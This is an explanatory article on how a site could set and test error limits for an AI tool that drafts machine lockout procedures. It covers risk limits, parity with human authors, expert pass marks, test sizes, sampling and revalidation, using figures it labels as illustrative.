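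Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* reprints a 2005 explanation by the standard's publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from how people built and use the program. Assessors can generally demonstrate numerically that a system meets its SIL target only for random hardware failures, so they usually have to judge software by the methods used to develop it. A SIL also applies to a complete safety function, never to a single component. For lockout, the complete function would include the draft, the review, the worker, the locks and the valves.

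Unlike ordinary software, a language model writes many drafts, and assessors can calculate an error rate by counting how many contain a critical error. That rate depends on the presses, drawings and instructions used in the test. A new type of press can raise it immediately, even if no part of the tool has worn out.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers systems that carry out safety functions, and a tool that writes instructions for a technician doesn't carry one out. Voting on the edition's first part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the edition to be available in early 2027. IEC (2026) lists a clarification on artificial intelligence among the changes. In the draft text published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies directly to one class of AI software, and to a second class only with extra requirements from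 ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### From an error probability to a score

To convert 0.1% or 0.0067% into a recall cutoff, the site has to measure how often drafts at each recall score contain a critical error, because recall doesn't show which items a draft omits.

Elkan faced a similar problem with naive Bayes classifiers, simple programs that estimate the probability of each class. Their estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1, but they usually rank cases in the right order. Elkan advised finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. For the press, experts would examine a large set of test drafts for critical errors without seeing the scores, then count the errors at each score.

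| Item recall (illustrative) | Test drafts | Drafts with a critical error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 2 | 0.07% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| 90% | 600 | 72 | 12% |
| 85% or less | 400 | 120 | 30% |

With a limit of 0.1%, only drafts with perfect recall qualify, and two errors among them are too few to show that their true error rate is below the limit. With a limit of 0.0067%, no recall score qualifies. The two faulty drafts with 100% recall might contain every step but in a dangerous order. Recall doesn't measure order, so raising the cutoff can't exclude them. The site would need a better metric or stronger safeguards after drafting.

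The table also shows why the site should check the error rate at each score as well as the overall rate for drafts at or above the cutoff. Drafts that score exactly 95% have an error rate of 4%. With a limit of 2%, a 95% cutoff would still seem acceptable, because the perfect drafts lower the average. Of the 4,000 drafts that score 95% or more, 42 have a critical error, or about 1%.

The conversion holds only while the mix of drafts stays the same. Elkan proved how the probability at a given score changes when the overall share of faulty cases changes, on the assumption that sound and faulty cases each keep the same spread of scores. In terms of odds, meaning the probability of an error divided by the probability of none, the result is:

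new odds at a score = old odds at that score × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

In the test, 234 of the 5,000 drafts, or 4.7%, had a critical error. If the site starts using the tool on older presses with poor drawings, and the overall critical-error rate rises to 10%, the rate among drafts with perfect recall rises from 0.07% to 0.15%. Those drafts would then exceed the 0.1% limit, even though their scores haven't changed.

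The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a tool that searches for the best score cutoff, but the user must first enter a gain or loss for each outcome, including an injury.

### Should a severe injury have a price?

Putting a price on an injury lets a site compare very different safety measures, but it also means that large enough savings can outweigh any number of injuries. HSE criticizes decisions based only on costs and benefits because they set no upper bound on risk. The employer also gets most of the savings, while the worker under the ram suffers the injury.

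HSE notes that fixed limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and so spend far too much on small risks. A limit also implies a monetary value for preventing an injury, even if no one states it. With a benefit of $400 per draft, the 0.0067% limit matches the break-even point only if a serious injury costs about $16 million. A site that adopts this limit but refuses to spend $500,000 on a guard that would prevent one serious injury is being inconsistent. HSE accepts some inconsistency of this kind, saying that the cost of preventing a death through a particular measure may reasonably differ from the value it uses in cost-benefit analysis.

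Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose to cap severe failures and price only the rest. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, and it compares ways of deploying a language model. Failures with a defensible price, such as wasted staff time, count as costs. Severe failures each get a maximum probability instead, which Abbas and colleagues describe as "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade". Among the systems that stay within every limit, the best is the one with the highest net value:

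net value = value of correct work − λ × (cost of running, retries and review + expected cost of priced failures)

Here λ converts costs into the units used for value, and equals 1 if both are in money.

Suppose the site has to choose between two tools. After running costs and minor errors, Tool A saves $400 per draft and has a critical-miss rate of 0.005%. Tool B saves $500 and has a rate of 0.02%. If a faulty draft costs $375,000, as before, A is worth $381 per draft and B $425, so B is the better choice when every error is given a price. Under RADE with a limit of 0.0067%, the site can't choose B, however much it saves.

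But under RADE, reducing critical errors further below the limit doesn't affect the choice of tool. If a third tool had a critical-miss rate of 0.001% and saved $399, a site using RADE would still choose Tool A for the extra dollar, although A makes five times as many potentially lethal errors. ALARP would require the site to choose the safer tool unless the extra cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For lockout procedures, the best combination is probably a fixed limit on critical errors, ALARP below that limit, and ordinary dollar values for errors such as a wrong contact name.

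Abbas and colleagues are more concerned about who sets the numbers. An operator gains from higher limits and lower prices, so they want regulators, independent bodies or the people at risk to help set them, and they want the reasons published. Harm to people who didn't accept the risk should be capped by default. The limits should also hold for each affected group, so a low average over 400 presses would not excuse a high rate on the oldest ten. They propose a framework but report no experiment, and they don't say what the limit for any particular failure should be.

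### If the inputs are guesses

These calculations can make guesses look more precise than they are. Nobody knows whether one in ten unnoticed faults causes a serious injury, or one in a hundred. The allowed critical-miss rate is 1.6% if every factual input in the earlier table is at its most lenient value, but 0.00015%, about ten thousand times lower, if every one is at its strictest.

A cutoff chosen without a calculation still relies on guesses about harm and benefit. A site that accepts a critical error in 1% of drafts is acting as if the harm from a faulty draft were only 99 times the benefit of a sound one. With a benefit of $400 per sound draft and 0.375 injuries per faulty draft, that values a serious injury at about $106,000. Managers may have approved that figure without knowing it, and few would defend it in front of their workers.

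Rough inputs can also be good enough for a decision. A tool with a critical-miss rate of 3% fails even with the most lenient combination of inputs, so refining them wouldn't change the result. A tool with a rate of 0.005% passes with the original values but fails if reviewers miss 67% of critical errors or if half of all unnoticed faults cause serious injury, so the site has to measure those two inputs better.

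When an input remains uncertain, the site should use the average of the plausible values, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the most likely value. Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that 1% of unnoticed faults cause serious injury and a 20% chance that 50% do. The weighted average is 10.8%, so using the most likely value, 1%, would make the limit almost eleven times too lenient.

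Experts can also estimate the ratio of L to B directly. The site could ask them how many sound drafts they would discard and rewrite by hand to keep one faulty draft out of use. An answer of 1,000 gives the 0.1% cutoff. In medicine, *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) tested a way to estimate treatment thresholds through this kind of intuitive weighing. The answers are still opinions, but the site can compare them, and it can ask the workers who open the presses as well as the managers who want the drafts.

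A site can get the number of uses from lockout records and estimate the reviewers' miss rate by planting errors. The chance of injury is much harder to measure because nobody can expose workers to a faulty procedure on purpose, and near-miss reports are incomplete. A site with no good estimate can set this chance to 100% and see whether the tool still passes. This lowers the limit from 0.0067% to 0.00067%. The tool with a rate of 0.005% would then fail, so releasing it would require evidence that most unnoticed faults don't cause serious injury.

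## Should the bar be what human authors achieve, or something stricter?

A limit based on tolerable harm requires estimates that many sites can't make reliably, such as how often an unnoticed fault injures someone. A site can avoid most of these estimates by comparing the tool with the people who write its procedures now. If the tool does at least as well as they do, switching to it shouldn't make the presses more dangerous. The site could also ask experts to set a pass mark, or refuse to accept any critical error. All figures for the press are again illustrative.

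### Parity in the draft European rules

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, dated July 2025, proposes a parity rule for AI in drug factories. PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, worked on the text with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Under the draft, an expert in the manufacturing process defines the acceptance criteria, and the firm must approve them before acceptance testing starts. Otherwise, a firm could look at the results and then choose a cutoff that its tool happened to meet.

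The criteria must also require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the firm has to know how well that process performs. The criteria can differ between subgroups, such as types of equipment or severities of defect. For example, a site with presses could set a separate criterion for machines with an accumulator.

The draft rule excludes language models, however well they perform, from any use with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that always give the same output for the same input. If language models are used in less critical work, qualified staff must make sure that the output is suitable. The draft applies to medicines, not machine repair, but the same reasoning would probably rule out AI-drafted lockout procedures at any level of accuracy.

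The exclusion may not last. *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's announcement of a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports that responses to a 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. In February 2026, industry representatives asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework, according to meeting notes from EMA (2026). The workshop's questions for experts included whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

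Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, found no final text of Annex 22 as of 11 August and reported that the inspectors planned to send one to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a supplier's guide updated on 19 October, still treats the annex as a consultation draft.

### How good are human authors?

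Most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate, according to Drapeau. For lockout, the closest published evidence comes from Quebec. Chinniah, Champoux and colleagues checked 31 written lockout programs from 29 factories and two hospitals to see which basic steps each included (*Comparative analysis of lockout programs and procedures applied to industrial machines*, 2008). *Study on Lockout Procedures for the Safety of Workers Intervening on Equipment* (Chinniah and Burlet-Vienney, 2013) gives the totals.

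| Step | Share of the 31 programs that included it |
|---|---|
| Apply locks | 100% |
| Verify that no energy remains | 94% |
| Isolate the machine from its energy sources | 74% |
| Notify the people affected | 67% |
| Release stored energy | 55% |
| Shut the machine down | 48% |

The average is 73%, and at most 48% of the programs could have contained all six steps. Nearly half left out the release of stored energy, which for the press means bleeding the accumulator and blocking the ram. About a third named gravity as a hazard, although some of the others may have counted it as mechanical energy. Only 10% set the order of the steps. The people who drafted the programs included a human resources employee and an engineering student on a placement.

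These figures are a poor baseline for the press because a lockout program sets general rules for a whole company, and a separate procedure for each machine might supply the missing step. The study is also old, and the researchers didn't watch anyone at work. For *Observation and analysis of 57 lockout procedures applied to machinery*, Poisson and Chinniah (2015) watched lockouts in eight Quebec sawmills and saw workers omit important steps. But that is evidence of how people carry out lockouts, and a worker can skip a step that the author wrote correctly.

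Nuclear safety analysts who lack their own measurements can look up estimated human error rates in tables. Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted the best-known set, in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*. A site could use a rate for omitted steps from these tables as a first guess, but that rate would describe different people doing different work.

A site that wants parity therefore has to measure its own authors. Its files usually contain only signed procedures that reviewers have already corrected, so it needs to save first drafts or ask technicians to write new ones. Experts can then mark the human and AI drafts against the same list of required items, without knowing who or what wrote each one. *Design of a Self-Audit Tool for the Application of Lockout on Machinery*, also from Quebec, includes 12 statements for checking whether a procedure is complete, which could help the site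 draw up that list.

The site also has to choose the right people for the comparison. If its best technician writes the procedures now, the tool has to match that technician. The bar is much lower if the alternative is a trainee or no procedure at all.

### Testing for parity

Finding no significant difference between human and AI drafts doesn't establish parity. With 20 drafts of each, even a large difference could go unnoticed. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the tool. Drug researchers use such tests when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take than the existing one and only has to work about as well. Before the test, they choose a margin, which is the largest loss of performance they would accept. For drafts, the tool passes if:

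upper confidence bound on (AI critical-miss rate − human critical-miss rate) < margin

Suppose a company has experts check 1,000 drafts by technicians and 1,000 by the tool. They find critical errors in 20 of the technicians' drafts (2%) and 22 of the tool's (2.2%). The difference is 0.2 percentage points, but its upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.3 points. If the allowed margin is 0.5 points, the tool fails, although it may be as good as the technicians, because the test hasn't ruled out a larger difference.

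In drug trials, researchers commonly set the margin as a fraction of the existing drug's known benefit, so a new drug must keep most of that benefit to pass. For lockout, the site can work out how many injuries a margin would allow. At the site with 400 presses, the expected number of serious injuries a year was 150 times the critical-miss rate. A margin of 0.5 percentage points would therefore allow 0.75 extra serious injuries a year, or three every four years.

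The European draft mentions no margin, so its rule, taken literally, sets the margin at zero. A tool would then have to perform measurably better than people to prove that it is no worse. In the example, it could have critical errors in at most 10 of its 1,000 drafts, half as many as the technicians. That requirement seems reasonable for procedures in which errors can kill people.

A site that allows a margin should compare every version of the tool with the original human baseline. If it compares each new version only with the previous one, five versions in a row could each be 0.5 points worse and still pass, and the fifth would be 2.5 points worse than the technicians.

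### Two objections to parity

One objection is that AI errors differ in kind from human ones. A technician who doesn't understand the hydraulics may write a vague step or leave a question in the margin, and the reviewer will know where to look. A language model can be, in Drapeau's words, "confidently wrong in the same register it is confidently right". Suppose both kinds of draft have a critical error 2% of the time, but reviewers catch 70% of the technicians' errors and 40% of the model's. Then 0.6% of the signed procedures drafted by technicians still have a critical error, compared with 1.2% of those drafted by the model.

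This is a good argument against comparing drafts, but the site can compare signed procedures instead. Drapeau recommends testing a particular person with a particular version of a tool on a particular task. The idea comes from sterile drug manufacturing, where staff run the whole filling process with a liquid that grows bacteria in place of the drug, and the people and equipment pass or fail together. For the press, the technician and reviewer would use the tool to produce signed procedures under normal time pressure, and experts would compare these with procedures the same staff produced without it. The comparison would also count any errors that arise because technicians trace fewer pipes and cables when they start from a draft. Different errors can be useful, because they make an independent second draft more likely to reveal gaps in the first.

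The other objection is that one model's flaw can recur in every procedure it drafts. A critical-miss rate of 2% means about eight faulty drafts for 400 presses. If ten technicians write the procedures, those eight might be unrelated slips. If the tool drafts them, the eight might be all the presses of one unusual type, or the tool might have a 2% chance of leaving the ram block out of all 400. The average number of faulty drafts is the same in each case, but in the last one an unlucky site has no sound procedures.

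Procedures written by people aren't independent of one another either. Chinniah and colleagues found that companies based their lockout programs on training courses, other plants' programs and material from the internet, so one bad template could spread through many workplaces. A recurring flaw is also easier to correct once someone notices it, because the site can search every procedure for the same gap. But a reviewer who has seen 50 procedures without a ram block may assume that these presses don't need one.

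The objection is still reasonable, so the site should require parity with human authors for each critical item and each type of press. It can also release procedures in small batches, with a full check at the machine before the next batch, to limit the damage from flaws the test missed.

Parity still holds as a minimum despite both objections. A tool whose drafts, after review, are worse than the present authors' makes the work more dangerous, and only a large benefit elsewhere could justify using it. But parity is weak as an upper target, because a tool can meet it while repeating every fault of the present process. If the site's technicians forget the ram block in one draft out of ten, a tool that omits it equally often meets the standard.

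### A pass mark set by experts

Examiners in medicine and education often can't rely on current performance as a standard, so they ask experts what a candidate should be able to do. The most widely used technique is the Angoff method, which has four steps:

1. The organisers recruit a panel of judges who know the work.
2. The judges agree on what a borderline candidate is like, meaning someone who is only just competent.
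3. For each item in the test, every judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would get it right.
4. The organisers average the estimates over all judges and items, and the result is the cutoff.

For the press, the judges would imagine a technician who is only just fit to write lockout procedures. Suppose they estimate that this person would have a 95% chance of including each of the five critical items and a 70% chance of including each of the other 15. The average, 76%, would be the passing score. A draft with 16 of the 20 items would score 80% and pass, even if the four missing items were all critical.

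The method also lowers the bar for steps that people find hard. If technicians often forget the ram block, the judges might put its probability at 50%. The cutoff then falls to 74%, and a draft with only 15 items passes. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Setting Mastery Learning Standards*, object to this logic in medical training because an item is no less important when only half of past learners managed it. They would have judges imagine someone well prepared for the next stage, partly because people tend to do worse with real patients than in a simulation. *Standard setting anchor statements* adds that judges have trouble identifying borderline candidates and estimating how they would perform.

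In 2014, Yudkowsky and other colleagues proposed a method for setting pass marks on checklists of clinical procedures. Judges first decide which items are essential for the patient's safety or comfort or for the outcome of the procedure, then set separate pass marks for those items and for the rest.

*Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (Tappan, Freeland and colleagues, 2025) compared this Patient Safety method with the Angoff, borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods. The test was a 48-item checklist for physiotherapy students helping patients move in bed. Nine judges applied the Patient Safety and Angoff methods in a two-hour online meeting. For the other two methods, assessors watched students and gave each an overall verdict. The borderline-group cutoff is the average score of the students they rated borderline, and the contrasting-groups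 cutoff is the score that best separates passes from fails.

| Method | Cutoff | Share of 92 earlier students who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 67.8% | 98.9% |
| Patient Safety | 85.0% of essential items and 66.1% of others | 96.7% |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% | 71.7% |
| Borderline group | 86.1% | 60.9% |

The cutoff for the total score differed by 18 points depending on the method, so calling a cutoff "expert-set" doesn't show how strict it is. Tappan and colleagues prefer the Patient Safety method, partly because students' scores on the safety items predicted the assessors' overall verdicts, while the total score had no statistically significant effect. That analysis included only 12 failing students, so the size of the safety items' effect is very uncertain.

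Even separate pass marks can be too lenient for lockout. The judges in this study classed 14 items as essential, and 85% of 14 is 11.9, so a student could miss two of them and pass. That may be acceptable for a student who will work under supervision, but a lockout procedure for the press that missed two essential items could leave out the ram block.

Stricter pass marks can require more training. Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches for Mastery Learning Standard Setting*, had 12 doctors set pass marks for inserting a catheter into a large vein at two places on the body. The Angoff method gave 91% and 90%, and the Patient Safety method gave 98% for both. Under the higher mark, 45% and 28% of the doctors who had passed would have needed more practice. Barsuk and colleagues didn't test whether the higher mark would have made patients safer.

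The strongest reason to use expert judgement is that experts can set a higher standard than people now achieve. A panel can decide that every press procedure must include the ram block, even if half of the existing ones don't. But a pass mark designed for people may not suit a language model. A trainee who knows enough to pass an exam will often ask for help with an unfamiliar machine, whereas a model may produce a draft that looks complete. If a model scores 75% on the dangerous-goods test, the pass mark for human trainees, that is therefore weak evidence that it is ready for the job.

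### No critical errors at all

Some assessments of clinical skills already apply an absolute standard. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a course in Nigeria on fitting hormonal contraceptive devices, in which trainees had to correctly perform all of the critical steps and 80% of the others. In *Development and Evaluation of a Proficiency-based and Simulation-based Surgical Skills Training*, students who made any critical error failed immediately. The European draft is stricter still because it would exclude language models from critical uses regardless of their test results.

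The case for an absolute standard is especially strong for lockout. The press has only five critical items, experts can list them in advance, and a worker under the ram cannot know that the author left one out. An absolute standard also means that nobody has to justify an acceptable number of missing ram blocks. Failing a single draft causes little delay, because a technician can correct it and submit it again in a few hours, much as trainees in Nigeria who failed received extra help and could try again.

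A site that insists on zero critical errors before releasing an AI drafting tool will never release one, because no test can prove that a tool will never make such an error. The site will keep its human authors, who don't meet that standard either. *Mastery Learning Ensures Correct Personal Protective Equipment Use in Simulated Clinical Encounters* shows how far experienced professionals can fall short. Judges classed 19 of 21 steps for putting on and removing protective equipment as critical, which led to a pass mark of 100%. Only 3 of 117 doctors met it before training. The organisers responded by training the doctors, and a site that rejects an AI tool should be just as ready to improve its human drafting.

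Suppose the technicians' drafts contain a critical error 2% of the time and the tool's 0.5%, and reviewers catch the same share of both. The site can then expect 3 serious injuries a year with the technicians and 0.75 with the tool. Rejecting the tool because it isn't perfect would therefore mean more than two extra serious injuries a year. The tool would pass if it only had to beat the technicians, but workers would still face about three times the yearly risk of death that the British safety regulator considers unacceptable.

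The site should therefore use the comparison with people to choose who or what writes the first draft, and the limit on harm to decide how much checking every procedure needs before use. To meet the earlier limit of 0.01 serious injuries a year, further checks would have to catch 98.7% of the critical errors that now get past review if the tool writes the drafts, and 99.7% if the technicians do. One more person reading the text is unlikely to catch that many. Whoever or whatever writes the drafts, the site would need checks that don't depend on them, such as tracing every energy source at the press.

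## How many test drafts are needed, and how long does the result hold?

A site can check the tool on only a finite number of drafts, so luck affects the result. Suppose experts check 100 drafts for the press and find critical errors in 3 (figures for the press are again illustrative). The observed critical-miss rate is 3%, but a tool with a true rate of 5% would do at least that well in about a quarter of such tests.

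The site should therefore compare its limit with the upper confidence bound, the highest error rate compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level. For 3 failures in 100 drafts, the 95% upper bound is about 7.6%. If the true rate were 7.6%, only about one in twenty 100-draft tests would have 3 or fewer failures. The upper bound would exceed a 5% limit even though the observed failure rate was only 3%.

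### Test sizes

The calculation is simplest when no draft fails. If the true critical-miss rate is p and the drafts are independent:

chance of no failures in n drafts = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hundred error-free drafts show that the error rate is below about 3%. To show that the rate is below a given limit, the site needs a number of error-free drafts equal to about 3 divided by that limit. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

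| Critical-miss rate to rule out | Drafts needed with no failures | With 1 failure | With 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 7,750 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 77,500 |
| 0.0067% | about 45,000 | about 71,200 | about 116,300 |

The limit in the last row comes from tolerating one serious injury in a century. If an expert needs an hour to check each draft, checking 45,000 would take more than 22 working years. A site with 400 presses would do better to spend 400 hours checking each procedure at its machine. A 45,000-draft test makes sense only for a supplier or an industry group that can share the result among many similar sites.

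Tests that allow no failures also often reject good tools. With a limit of 0.1%, a tool whose true failure rate is 0.05% has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 drafts without a failure. A larger test that allows 3 failures raises its chance of passing to 46%. The site has to choose the number of drafts and permitted failures in advance. If it repeats the test after each failed attempt, a tool exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time and a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

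### How much evidence is enough?

The probability that the tool is safe depends on what the site knew before the test as well as on the test results, so a 95% bound does not give that probability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes account of this prior knowledge and of the consequences of a wrong decision. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output, but the mathematics also applies to drafts.

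Kaur compares two possibilities. Either the tool is unsafe, with a critical-miss rate of p, or it is acceptable, with a lower rate, usually set at half of p. A clean test of n drafts multiplies the odds that the tool is unsafe by:

evidence factor = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A factor of 1 means that the test provided no information, and a smaller factor is stronger evidence of safety. The factor the site needs depends on two inputs. The loss ratio is the cost of releasing an unsafe tool divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The prior odds are the probability, before the test, that the tool is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable. Release makes sense if the odds after the test are no more than 1 ÷ loss ratio, so:

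required factor = 1 ÷ (loss ratio × prior odds)

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, a clean test must reduce the odds that the tool is unsafe by a factor of at least 100. That takes 915 clean drafts for an error rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. These numbers are about three times as large as the rule of three requires, because a merely acceptable tool would often fail the test too. A tool with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of producing 299 clean drafts, and one with a 0.5% rate has only a 22% chance, so a clean test of that size reduces the odds that the tool is unsafe by a factor of only about 4.5.

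The loss ratio affects the number of drafts less than the rate does. At a rate of 0.1%, a loss ratio ten times larger adds about 4,600 drafts, whereas a rate ten times lower multiplies the number of drafts by ten. The prior odds are easier to abuse. If a supplier puts the odds that its tool is unsafe at 1 to 1,000, and the loss ratio is also 1,000, the required factor is 1 and no test is needed. Favourable prior odds therefore need separate evidence, such as results from similar presses.

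The same formula gives the lowest rate that a feasible test can certify:

lowest rate ≈ 2 × ln(1 ÷ required factor) ÷ largest feasible number of drafts

With at most 100,000 drafts and a required factor of 0.01, the lowest rate that testing can certify is 0.0092%. The press's limit of 0.0067% is lower and would take about 138,000 clean drafts. A site that can check only 5,000 drafts can't certify a rate below 0.18%. For rates too low to certify, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger tests.

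Clean tests are still worth running for more common failures. Kaur examined eight published test suites for AI models, the largest with 2,100 cases. Seven were large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing, but none were large enough to achieve this for a 0.1% harm rate. Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them, so the comparison covers only test size.

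When failures are rare, one failure is far more informative than a clean test. At a failure rate of 0.01%, 520 clean drafts lower the odds that the tool is unsafe by less than 3%, while one failure in 520 drafts nearly doubles those odds.

Testers can get the same evidence from fewer test drafts by choosing hard cases, such as presses whose accumulator appears only on a second drawing. In Kaur's illustration, an unsafe tool fails a hard test 90% of the time and an acceptable one fails it 10% of the time. Passing that test once provides as much evidence as passing about 4,400 ordinary cases at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the acceptable tool also fails 90% of the time, passing is no evidence of safety. To learn how often an unsafe tool fails the hard cases, testers need to try them on a tool they already know to be unsafe. Hard cases also cover only the failures that somebody thought of.

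### Drafts built from the same templates

All these test sizes assume independent drafts. If many test procedures come from the same template, the tool may get all of them right or all of them wrong for the same reason. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of drafts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the average number of drafts per template, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly results from the same template are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a site tests 3,000 press procedures built from 30 templates, so m is 100, and finds no failures.

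| ρ (illustrative) | Effective number of drafts | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Adding drafts from the same templates soon stops helping. With 30 templates and ρ at 0.1, the effective number of drafts cannot exceed 300, however many drafts the site tests. The site would need about 300 templates to support a limit of 0.1%.

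Kaur calls the correction a rough approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final bound. A test with no failures can't show whether failures cluster, so the site could estimate ρ from less serious omissions, which are more common, or assume a high value.

Drafting the same procedure repeatedly can make test results hard to interpret. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four problem cases among 328 prompts, although the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can't use those figures to calculate the share of bad responses, which is what users experience. Ten drafts for each of 400 presses are not 4,000 independent drafts, so the report should state how many presses and templates the site tested.

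The results of even a large, varied test apply only to cases like those tested. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test cases to real use, a clean test places no upper limit on the error rate in use. This is a serious concern for lockout because the test presses must already have reference procedures. Presses without them may be older and have poorer drawings, and they are the ones the site most needs the tool for.

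### When failures are too rare to test for

Aviation engineers faced the same problem with flight software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Software at that limit would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to reach the first expected failure.

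They also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have several teams write separate versions of the program and let the versions vote. This works only if the versions fail independently, but in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

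The limit for the press is much less demanding. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 16 days. A drafting tool fits this exception because a model can write drafts much faster than a site needs them. But Butler and Finelli warn that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct. For lockout drafts, this checking takes most of the time. A site will be tempted to hand it to an automated grader, which can also make mistakes.

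Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified, so other safeguards have to supplement the test. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing a system from the start so that engineers can verify it by formal mathematical methods. A site could apply a simple version of this idea by keeping a register of each press's energy sources and using an ordinary program to block any draft that omits an isolation step for a listed source. Engineers can verify such a program much more thoroughly than a language model. If the register was correct, the program would stop such omissions however often the model made them.

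A technician's check at the machine is another safeguard, but its effect is easy to overstate. With about 300 trials of each and no misses, a site could show that the tool's critical-miss rate is below 1% and that the check misses fewer than 1% of planted errors. Multiplying the two gives a combined rate below 0.01%, but this holds only if the check catches the tool's actual errors at least as well as the planted ones. If the technician uses the same outdated drawing that caused the tool's error, the combined rate could be close to 1%. Planted errors should therefore imitate the tool's real mistakes.

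### Sampling a batch

Acceptance sampling lets manufacturers decide whether to accept a batch of goods without inspecting every item. An inspector examines a random sample and accepts the batch if the number of defects is no higher than a limit fixed in advance. Many plans have separate limits for critical defects, which could injure someone, major defects, which make the product unfit for use, and minor defects. The limit for critical defects is often zero, so the inspector rejects the whole batch if the sample contains even one.

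For a batch of 400 press drafts, the site might check 50 and apply these limits:

| Defect class (illustrative) | Example | Accept the batch if the sample has |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | No block under the ram | 0 drafts with such an error |
| Major | Wrong valve number that the technician would have to trace | At most 3 |
| Minor | Missing revision date | At most 5 |

This applies the veto rule to a batch, but allowing no critical errors in the sample doesn't guarantee that the batch has none. If 12 of the 400 drafts have a critical error, there is a 20% chance that the sample includes none of them. If only one draft is faulty, the batch passes 87.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding that one draft, the site would have to check 380 of the 400.

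Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to control major and minor errors, which cause delay if a few slip through. For critical items, it can reveal a tool that has gone badly wrong, but it can't replace checking every draft. If a batch fails, the site should inspect all of it. Drawing another sample in the hope of a better result would undermine the sampling plan.

### When a pass expires

A test result applies to the version of the tool, the documents and the kinds of machine covered by the test. When one of these changes, the old bound may no longer hold.

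| Change | Why the old result may not apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New type of equipment | The test included no such machines | Run a separate test for that type, and check every draft at the machine until it passes |
| New model, prompt or settings | Any error rate can rise, even if the average improves | Compare the versions on the same machines, then test the new one on unseen machines |
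| Altered machine or outdated source document | A draft can match its source and still be wrong | Correct the source and the reference, then redraft and check the affected procedures |
| Tuning on the test cases | The score may reflect practice on those cases | Test again with cases the developers have never seen |

Developers can tune a tool to its test without meaning to cheat. An engineer sees that the tool missed the accumulator on one test press, adds a sentence to the prompt and runs the test again. The tool now gets that press right, but this is weak evidence that it will get others right. The site should reserve some machines for the final test and replace them once the developers have seen the results. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such test sets under controlled access.

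Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, treat testing after release as a separate phase. GAINE is a framework developed at Idaho National Laboratory for choosing how to evaluate language models in the nuclear industry. Its four phases are data, development, deployment and monitoring. In each, evaluators ask whether the system was built correctly, whether it works for its users and how it compares with other versions. Each question has an automated form and one that needs people, which makes 24 kinds of evaluation.

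During monitoring, automated tests requalify the system and track its performance against earlier results. Experts periodically review whether it still meets requirements, and audits cover users' actual work. Boring and colleagues consider human evaluation indispensable for certifying output that people will use in safety-critical work and for checking whether a model suits a new context. In a separate study of small language models for nuclear applications, they found that good automated results don't always match people's experience of using a system.

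GAINE permits lighter testing for a slight refinement to a well-established model. That is sensible for a search tool, but changing a drafting tool's instructions can have a large effect. In the AI clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, such changes had a large effect on major omissions. A site should judge a change by its effect on the drafts, whatever the supplier calls it. GAINE gives no error limits or test sizes, so the site also has to set those.

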